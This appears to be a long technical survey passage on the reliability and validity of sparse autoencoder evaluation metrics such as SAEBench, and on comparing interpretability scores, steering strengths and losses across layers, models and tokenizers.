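Researchers can test a score's reliability by evaluating the same SAE again with new random choices, such as different example texts, by training the SAE again from another seed, or by evaluating it a little earlier in training. Karvonen and colleagues required every metric in SAEBench to be deterministic. Fixing the random seed makes a metric deterministic, but the score then repeats only because the random choices are the same.

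Psychologists express reliability as a share of variance. For a set of SAEs, it is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}}$ is the variance of the SAEs' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of one SAE. Reliability therefore depends on which SAEs people compare. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the SAEs' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, reliability is 0.90. If they are close variants with a standard deviation of 0.003, the same metric has a reliability of 0.08.

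To test validity, we would ideally correlate the score with a direct measurement of the attribute it is named for. If the noise is unrelated to the attribute, this correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. A score with no noise can still be invalid. The odd-count score is perfectly reliable, but the only useful thing it responds to is dead latents, whose count of zero is even.

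### Eight scores and several winners

SAEBench scores each SAE in eight ways. Two are loss recovered and automated interpretability. The other six test concepts that the experimenter chose in advance.

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a probe for a concept, such as a profession or a language, on only one, two or five latents |
| Absorption | Check how often the main latent for a property such as "starts with S" misses a word while other latents carry the information |
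| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French |
| Unlearning | Force latents for hazardous biology to negative values, and check that the model fails biology questions but not others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe that confuses profession with gender, ablate the latents most related to gender, and measure how much accuracy on profession returns |
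| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate the latents most related to one class, and compare the damage to its probe with the damage to the probes for other classes |

On loss recovered with an L0 below 100, the seven designs ranked, from best to worst, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of positions, and p-annealing gradually moves the penalty from L1 towards a count. Matryoshka's five wins were on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. ReLU also ranked last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at probing with a single latent.

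The best dictionary size also depends on the score. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption worsened for every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka. They therefore report the scores separately. They argue that any weights for combining them would be arbitrary, because people use SAEs for different purposes and the metrics differ in scale and noise. No design did best on all eight metrics, so the choice of weights could change which one ranked first.

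### What a second run changes

Chanin audited six of these scores, including two versions of sparse probing. SAEBench originally used five probing datasets, and a later version uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. To measure noise, Chanin evaluated one public SAE five times, with a different random seed each time. The SAE has 65,000 latents and is at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
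|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column applies when someone has evaluated two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. Because $s$ itself comes from only five runs, Chanin uses the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the difference must exceed

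$$t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to count as real at the usual 95% level. With TPP on 10 latents, the average score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.039. A rival SAE would need more than two and a half times the score to be a clear winner.

RAVEL averages two scores that vary much more between runs than the average does. One measures whether an edit changes the intended fact, and the other measures whether it leaves other facts alone. Their standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it is only 0.001, so runs that do better on one score must do worse on the other by almost the same amount. Anyone who wants to know how strong or how clean an edit is needs to look at the two scores separately.

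Chanin recommends these thresholds as a rule of thumb and says that noise varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but for some scores it varies far more. With SCR on 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 for an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 for one on GPT-2 Small. For the GPT-2 Small SAE, the smallest reliable difference is 0.24, which is larger than its score of 0.22.

Noise also makes it harder to combine scores. Suppose one SAE is ahead by 0.02 on probing with 113 datasets, and another is ahead by 0.05 on SCR with 500 latents. A plain average puts the second SAE ahead, but the first SAE's lead is 10 standard deviations of noise and the second's is about 2.

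### Scores that fall during training

A score for SAE quality should rise as the SAE trains. To check this, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at many points during training. Most scores rose, but TPP fell in all four SAEs whenever the test ablated 50 latents or more, and SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at every number of latents from 2 to 500.

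The results with 500 latents matter least, because Karvonen and colleagues had already cautioned that the pattern of results does not hold there. With 20 latents, the setting they use for their main results, TPP rose in three of the four SAEs, but SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens in the two BatchTopK SAEs. Over the whole run, the fall in SCR is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

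Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric, but SCR may correctly measure something narrower than quality. If training gradually spreads the concept of gender over more latents, ablating 20 of them removes less of it, and the lower score reflects that change. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such splitting also explains why SCR gets worse in larger dictionaries. This explanation would justify using SCR to measure how concentrated a concept is, but not to decide which SAE is better.

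### Close variants and lucky seeds

New SAE designs usually differ only slightly from old ones. Chanin therefore trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, each with three seeds. The versions differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used, from one to four. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin split the variance in scores into parts due to the version, the training seed and the checkpoint.

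The version accounted for 5% of the variance in five-dataset probing with one latent, and the seed for 71%. For SCR with 10 latents, the figures were 9% and 45%. If we treat 9% as the reliability, the SCR score's correlation with the true quality of such versions could be at most 0.3. This estimate is rough, partly because the variance between checkpoints includes real progress. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a version share above 20%, a share that pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand times. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, one is the share of latents that aren't dead, and the others are RAVEL and 113-dataset probing with one latent and with five.

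For nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Someone who trained each version once and tested it with one of these metrics would have reported a winner that depended largely on the seed. If every winner were random, about 13 of the metrics (38%) would be expected to have a different winner for each seed, so the count of nine is not itself evidence of unreliability.

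Chanin also compared how different metrics ranked the same four SAEs. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and 0.08 for the close variants. Noise alone can cause a drop like this, though it probably isn't the whole explanation here. If two metrics tracked exactly the same attribute but had independent noise, their correlation would equal their reliability, which in the earlier example was 0.90 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. But the version with one nested portion ranked first on reconstruction error with all three seeds, while the version with two ranked first on 113-dataset probing with five latents every time. Three seeds agree by chance one time in 16, so the second result is weaker, but it suggests that these metrics track different attributes.

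### A perfect dictionary that loses

To test validity, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, so he trained 35 on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, while the data had 16,384 features. Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for this data and correlated each with the direction score, which depends only on the latents' directions. Chanin could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL because artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

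Sparse probing tracked the direction score fairly well. With 16 latents, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of two or three. The single-feature correlation is lower partly because of a ceiling effect, since probing accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE while direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on features too rare for an SAE of this size to be expected to learn, where a valid score should have shown no relation. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so with 50 or 500 latents the better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

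Chanin also included an oracle, an SAE built from the true directions of the 4,096 most common features, with the exact value of each feature at every position. On SCR with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Every SCR task concerned features the oracle had, so its lack of the other 12,288 features does little to explain the low score. Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka won on five metrics, including these two and absorption, which the audit did not cover.

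However, the metrics that did well in the audit can miss an obvious defect. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, so that every latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. A second control used an SAE with random weights but the same L0 as the original.

| Score | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
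| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, so they can't detect wrong decoder directions, even if every direction is wrong. They are reasonable scores for the encoder, but steering a model by adding a latent's direction requires a score that also tests the decoder. SCR and TPP test the decoder, but they are poor at ranking SAEs that work.

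### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

Automated interpretability scores depend on the mixture of test texts. In SAEBench, the judge model sees 14 texts for each latent, ten random ones and four known to activate it. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, slightly more often than the actual judge was for the SAE with random weights. The average score of 0.839 in Chanin's five runs is only 44% of the way from that baseline to perfect prediction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 activating and 50 inactive texts, so guessing gives 50%, and its score of 0.90 for a trained SAE is 80% of the way from there to perfect prediction.

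The score also doesn't require the network to have learned anything. In "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" (2025), Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each token its own vector and carries it to later layers. A latent that is active on one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network does anything useful with that word.

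Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison between SAEs on the final version of Pythia-1B and SAEs on the same model before training. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, while sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher. They scored descriptions with a different method from Heap and colleagues, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. The automated interpretability score can still be useful despite these results, but a latent can be highly predictable without corresponding to anything the network has learned.

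TPP was higher for the untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of a bad metric. TPP measures changes in the accuracy of a model's own probes, and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy, so comparing the two models can mislead. On the probing tasks, for example, probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one. This is a good reason not to compare TPP across models, but it doesn't explain why the untrained model scored higher. A probe that starts at 84% can lose 34 points before it reaches chance, compared with 44 for one that starts at 94%, so a lower start should, if anything, limit the score.

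### Autoencoders that are partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network but makes part of the SAE random. One control fixes the decoder directions at random values throughout training, and another does the same with the encoder weights. A third trains the decoder directions but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The paper reports that such controls come close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

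Each pair uses whichever control did best on that score. No single control matches the trained SAE throughout, as the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
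| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper made 30 comparisons of this kind across three sites and two designs. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, a difference has to be large to reach significance, so the remaining cases don't show that the SAEs were equally good. The gap on automated interpretability comes from single runs with 200 latents. Chanin's repeated runs of that size had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 is hard to tell from noise.

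The controls are also less random than they sound. Shi and colleagues point out that the unfrozen parts are still trained, including biases, thresholds and one of the two weight matrices. The decoder that stays near its start is even less constrained. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent can point substantially towards a real feature and still count as nearly random. When the paper raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 to a new direction, RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are modest, so a weaker form of the paper's argument still holds.

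RAVEL barely separated trained SAEs from controls at the other two sites, where the SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and most controls scored about 0.49. An edit with no effect would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone. One control on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 even though it had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 50%.

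A stricter causal test distinguishes a random decoder from a trained one. On the task with two names, Makelov and colleagues checked whether editing a small number of latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in the activation from another prompt. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. The test limits how many latents the experimenter may edit and specifies exactly what the edit must achieve, which makes it harder for many random directions to combine to produce the effect.

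### Reconstruction without recovery

The same paper tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at once, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, four designs all explained about 71% of the variance but recovered very different shares of the features. TopK recovered 43%, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

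TopK and BatchTopK differed even more when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

These results clearly support the paper's conclusion that good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the true features, but they don't show that explained variance is useless for ranking SAEs. On the more structured data of *SynthSAEBench*, with an L0 of 20, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by a measure of how closely their latents match the true features, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. With an L0 of 100, only two designs with nearly equal scores changed places. Whether the ranking holds for a language model depends on which kind of artificial data resembles the model's activations and on whether L0 is near the right value.

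### Chess boards as an answer key

An earlier paper by Karvonen et al., "Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models" (2024), scored SAEs on networks trained on chess and Othello moves in two ways. Coverage measures how well single latents classify facts about the board. Board reconstruction measures how well the position in new games can be rebuilt from the latents that are nearly always right when active.

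Shi and colleagues report that the best chess SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction. SAEs on an untrained network of the same design scored 0.11 and 0.01 respectively. The untrained-network control works far better here than for automated interpretability. A network has to compute where the pieces are from the whole list of moves, so an SAE finds little of this information in an untrained one.

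Loss recovered was a poor guide to how well SAEs scored against the known board state. Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than p-annealed SAEs, but p-annealed SAEs did at least as well on coverage. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the board scores than SAEs with 4,096, although their loss recovered and sparsity were indistinguishable. Karvonen and colleagues later found a similar reversal in Gemma-2-2B, where Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered and p-annealed SAEs did better on absorption, so the chess result seems to hold beyond board games.

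Even a score computed against known answers should be checked for answers that are easy to guess. At layer 1 of the chess network, the board reconstruction score was 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces in the games are still on their starting squares, and their positions can be predicted without following any moves. When the experimenters excluded those pieces, the score fell to 0.01. Castling rights had a similar problem. Probes for them scored 0.89 on an untrained network, because the right to castle is related to the move number and to patterns in the written moves.

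Low scores need checking too. Probes did poorly on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and SAEs did worst on the same concepts. The network may not represent those concepts well, in which case an SAE shouldn't be penalized for failing to find them. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent of the masking check in the benchmarks for language models.

### From a good score to a causal claim

Researchers often use a score to support a causal claim, for example that a latent helps produce a network's answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that this step needs assumptions that papers rarely state. In econometrics, a quantity is identified if only one value is compatible with the data and assumptions. Lin and Liu say that a high score for faithfulness or interpretability means an explanation is consistent with the network, but doesn't rule out other explanations.

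For SAEs, they list four assumptions. The latents must correspond to the network's own features instead of being one of many possible decompositions. They must not break down into simpler features, each must stand for one concept, and together they must include everything that matters for the behaviour. There is evidence against the first assumption. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that about a third of them captured something the smaller one had missed.

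Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind causal claims. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The sample is small, hand-picked and coded by one person, and six of the ten papers did discuss some assumptions, so the lack of a separate section is partly a matter of format. A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no such section, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text. The recommendation is sensible even without these counts. A paper that makes a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if they failed.

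Researchers commonly find the latents for a behaviour by correlating their activity with the model's output over ordinary prompts, and then steer the model with those latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that these correlations generally can't determine what the steering will do.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 3 on every prompt. One model's output is $x_1$, and another's is $x_1 + 5(x_2 - 3)$. Their outputs are identical on every prompt, so any score calculated from activations and outputs on these prompts is the same for both. If we steer by adding 1 to $x_2$, the first model's output doesn't change and the second's rises by 5. The same construction works whenever an edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't vary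 across the prompts.

Someone with access to the model can do better, because its gradients show how it responds in every direction. If an intervention changes each activation $H$ by $\Delta(H)$ and the output is $F(H)$, the average effect is, to first order,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient with predictions from linear probes, using four pairs of models and SAEs. When ablating a single latent had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance, presumably because it used only the last position and so predicted no change when a latent was inactive there.

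In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on ordinary activity selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

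The tests used prompts in groups of at most 11, and 11 activations can vary in at most 10 directions out of thousands. More varied prompts would cover more directions and leave less undetermined. The gradient describes small edits better than large ones, so anyone planning a large change to a latent should still make the change and measure its effect.

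## Comparing scores across layers, models and sizes

If ablating part of a small model and part of a large one each raises the loss by 0.05 nats, the two parts may still not matter equally. A score can be compared between two settings only if it measures the same attribute in both, in the same unit and from the same starting point. For a ratio such as "twice as faithful" to be meaningful, that starting point must also be a true zero, where none of the attribute is present. Loss recovered often can't be compared across sites because each site's ablation sets its own unit, so changing the baseline could reverse the ranking of two MLPs.

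### Why later activations are longer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measured the length, or norm, of the residual stream at each layer. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold in total. Most of the other models they checked also had long stretches of exponential growth, but the norm fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

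Adding vectors together tends to produce growth anyway. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* has a short derivation. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) assumes that each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1. The squared lengths then add up on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\lVert h_l\rVert^2 = L,$$

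so the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. From layer 5 to layer 41 this would give a factor of only 2.9. The updates in GPT-2 XL must therefore get longer with depth, or point partly along the existing stream. Heimersheim and Turner found some evidence that they get longer, since the weights that determine what attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. Their favoured explanation is that a layer can't easily erase what earlier layers wrote, because it reads only a normalised copy of the stream, but it can drown the old content out by writing something bigger.

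Each update also has less effect on a longer stream, because a layer writes similar updates for activations with the same direction but different lengths (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*). Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 2 turns the stream by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 10 turns by only 6.

### Reconstruction error at two layers

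We can't compare raw squared errors from two layers directly, because squared error grows with the square of the activations' length. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that this length can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The developers therefore divided all the activations at each site by one number, chosen to make their mean squared length 1.

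Dividing by the mean squared length gives the errors a common unit, but the resulting score also counts how well the SAE reproduces the average activation, which is the same for every input. Suppose the mean squared length is 100 at two layers, and the average activation accounts for 80 of this at layer A and 20 at layer B. An SAE with a squared error of 10 has a normalised error of 10% at both layers. Explained variance, which leaves out the average activation, is 50% at A and 87.5% at B. Explained variance is therefore better for comparing how much of the difference between inputs an SAE captures.

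One can also normalise each activation separately, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) does to train a single SAE on activations from several layers. This changes how much each token counts. If two tokens have squared lengths of 100 and 1 and squared errors of 5 and 0.5, the total error is 5.4% of the total squared length, but the average of the two tokens' percentage errors (5% and 50%) is 27.5%. The average is probably closer to what matters for behaviour, since later layers normalise each token separately when they read the stream.

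Normalisation can't make two scores comparable if they were computed on different tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections exclude tokens that mark the start, end or padding of a text. Qwen Scope excludes activations with large norms but doesn't specify the cutoff, so the paper tries 5, 10 and 20 times the median. A few enormous activations can account for much of the variance, so published scores from these collections aren't comparable until someone recomputes them on the same tokens.

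### Steering with equal force

A steering vector of fixed length can be large relative to the activations in one model and negligible in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation norms of about 1,577, 772 and 35 at the steered layers of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model. A vector of length 10 is therefore 29% of the average norm in the Llama model but only 0.6% in the Qwen model.

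The usual remedy is to set the vector's length as a fraction of the norm, as in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). The latter overstates the case in claiming that this fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. A push of 20% at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL would shrink to about 4% of the norm by layer 41 if no later layer amplified it. A push of 20% applied at layer 41 is still at full strength there, but it has few layers left to act on.

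The size of a push can also be measured against the natural difference, meaning the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, instead of the activation norm. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model with directions for emotions, the norms were 244 to 391, but the average differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of only 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would have been about seven times as large as any such difference in the data, so the paper rejects the norm as a unit. The choice of unit can change which of two pushes counts as larger. Suppose the norm is 100 at layer A and 300 at layer B, and the natural difference is 10 at A and 60 at B. A push of 15 at A is 15% of the norm and 1.5 natural differences. A push of 60 at B is 20% of the norm but only 1 natural difference.

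Even at a single layer, the norm depends on which text it is measured over. In the Qwen experiment, it averaged 1,577 over the prompts but about 840 over the text the model wrote, so a push of 1,000 was 63% of the first average and 119% of the second.

Researchers can also be too quick to explain results by differences in scale. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering stopped working at layer 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters. The activation norm was about 188 there, compared with 75 at layer 22, and the paper concludes that its fixed coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force. But it also says that the norm scales each coefficient's force. If so, the force relative to the activation was the same at both layers, and the failure needs another explanation, perhaps how close layer 24 is to the output.

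*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the relative strength alongside the raw coefficient. It also tries a range of coefficients at each layer and picks the feasible one that changes the behaviour most. Comparing layers at these coefficients is a sensible alternative to comparing them at equal strength, because it compares the largest feasible change in behaviour found at each layer.

### Loss per token and bits per byte

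Two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their losses per token are averages over different units. Suppose model A splits a text into 250 tokens and model B splits it into 200. A looks better per token, with a loss of 2.4 nats to B's 2.8. But A's total loss on the text is 600 nats and B's is 560, so B gave the text a higher probability.

Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

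$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

Per byte, A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.81. These scores are comparable because the number of bytes depends only on the text. The loss that an SAE adds needs the same conversion, since 0.10 nats per token comes to 25 nats over the 250 tokens of this text in A, but 20 nats over the 200 tokens in B. L0 is also measured per token, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 uses 12,500 latent activations to represent the text in A and 10,000 in B.

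The comparison still requires the same text and the same amount of preceding context. It doesn't work well across languages, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one.

### Damage measured in training compute

Models of different sizes can be hard to compare even when they share a tokenizer, because the same small reduction in loss takes much more compute as models improve. An SAE that adds 0.06 nats might undo a little of a small model's training but most of a large one's. Gao and colleagues therefore propose expressing the damage as training compute. They measure the loss with the reconstruction in place, work out how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to that loss, and divide this by the compute used for the original model. For their GPT-4 SAE, the result was 10%.

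The conversion needs a curve that relates compute $C$ to loss. A common form is $L(C) = E + AC^{-a}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The remaining share of compute is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-E}{L_{\text{orig}}-E}\right)^{-1/a}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, $E$ is 1.5 and the SAE adds 0.06 nats. With $a = 0.05$ the share is 10%, and with $a = 0.15$ it is 47%. Within one model, ranking SAEs by this score gives the same order as ranking them by added loss. Across model families, the score also depends on how efficiently each family turns compute into lower loss.

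The score is an improvement for comparing models of different sizes because it has a meaningful unit and doesn't need an ablation. But it requires a series of models with the same data, tokenizer and training method, and outsiders don't have such a series for GPT-4. It also treats models with equal loss as equally good, even though GPT-4 with an SAE might lose one rare ability completely while a smaller model would be slightly worse at everything. The 10% figure applies to one site, five-sixths of the way through the network, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing activations with SAE reconstructions at several layers.

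With 32 active latents per position, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed dictionaries with more latents to reach the same normalised error. If researchers keep the dictionary the same size and scores fall as models grow, part of the fall may come from the dictionary being too small for the larger models.

### One French neuron in two models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating a French-text neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

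The models were trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, so their losses have a common unit, but each percentage is relative to a different loss. If the small model's loss on French were 4 nats and the large model's were 2, the increases would be 0.32 and 0.004 nats, a factor of 80 instead of 40. Ablating this neuron does less damage in the large model whether the increase is measured in nats or percentages, but "40 times less" is true only in percentages.

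This difference does not by itself show that the large model's knowledge of French is less concentrated. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so a single neuron is a 44 times smaller share of the large model. We would expect roughly the observed difference if the same proportion of each model's neurons were used for French and each of those neurons contributed equally. The large model may also have several neurons that can replace one another, in which case ablating one would do little damage even if they were important together. One could test this by ablating the 1, 10 and 100 neurons most responsive to French in each model and plotting the damage against both the number of neurons ablated and their share of the network.

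Gurnee and colleagues also found that representations become sparser on average as models grow. To measure this, they took each model's best test score across all its layers, which favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from.

### When the metric bends the trend

A trend across model sizes can also depend on how the metric turns small improvements into a score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines "emergent abilities", which seem absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is $p^5$, while its expected number of wrong tokens is $5(1-p)$.

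| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, but the second gain in accuracy is three times the first. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Performance jumped when they counted only exact answers but improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, which give full marks or none for each question.

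Both metrics rank the three models in the table in the same order, so neither is simply wrong. Exact answers matter to someone who needs correct sums. But whether performance "rose suddenly" depends on the relative size of the steps between scores, which an increasing transformation can change.

The claim that performance stayed at chance up to a certain size and then rose is stronger, because a flat stretch stays flat under any increasing transformation of the score. But it is hard to show that performance really was flat. If a model gets each token right with probability $p = 0.3$, it gets all five tokens of an answer right only 0.2% of the time, so a test of 100 questions would probably show zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more test questions, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance.

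Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with results from more than 30 models. On two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, models performed no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability given to the correct answer showed the same threshold, although that metric is continuous. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this needn't reflect any knowledge. A model can improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each of four answers a probability of 25% instead of always picking one at random with complete confidence.

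This is good evidence that some thresholds don't come from all-or-nothing marking. But Du and colleagues found that loss predicts performance when data, tokenizer and architecture are fixed, so a model with a different tokenizer would have a threshold other than 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, but these include word length and vocabulary, which describe a model's text rather than its success at a task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that jumps on one metric and rises gradually on another should count as emergent. The answer depends on which metric the claim is about.

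The same distortion can occur in interpretability. If researchers count a feature as recovered when some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, the share of recovered features can jump while the average similarity rises slowly.

### Averaging scores with different references

Researchers who compare methods over many sites often divide each result by that of a reference method and average the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against using the arithmetic mean for this when summarising computer benchmarks. Suppose SAE design P adds 0.10 nats of loss at one site and 0.40 at another, and design Q adds 0.20 at both. With P as the reference, Q's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% worse. If Q is the reference instead, P's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so P looks 25% worse.

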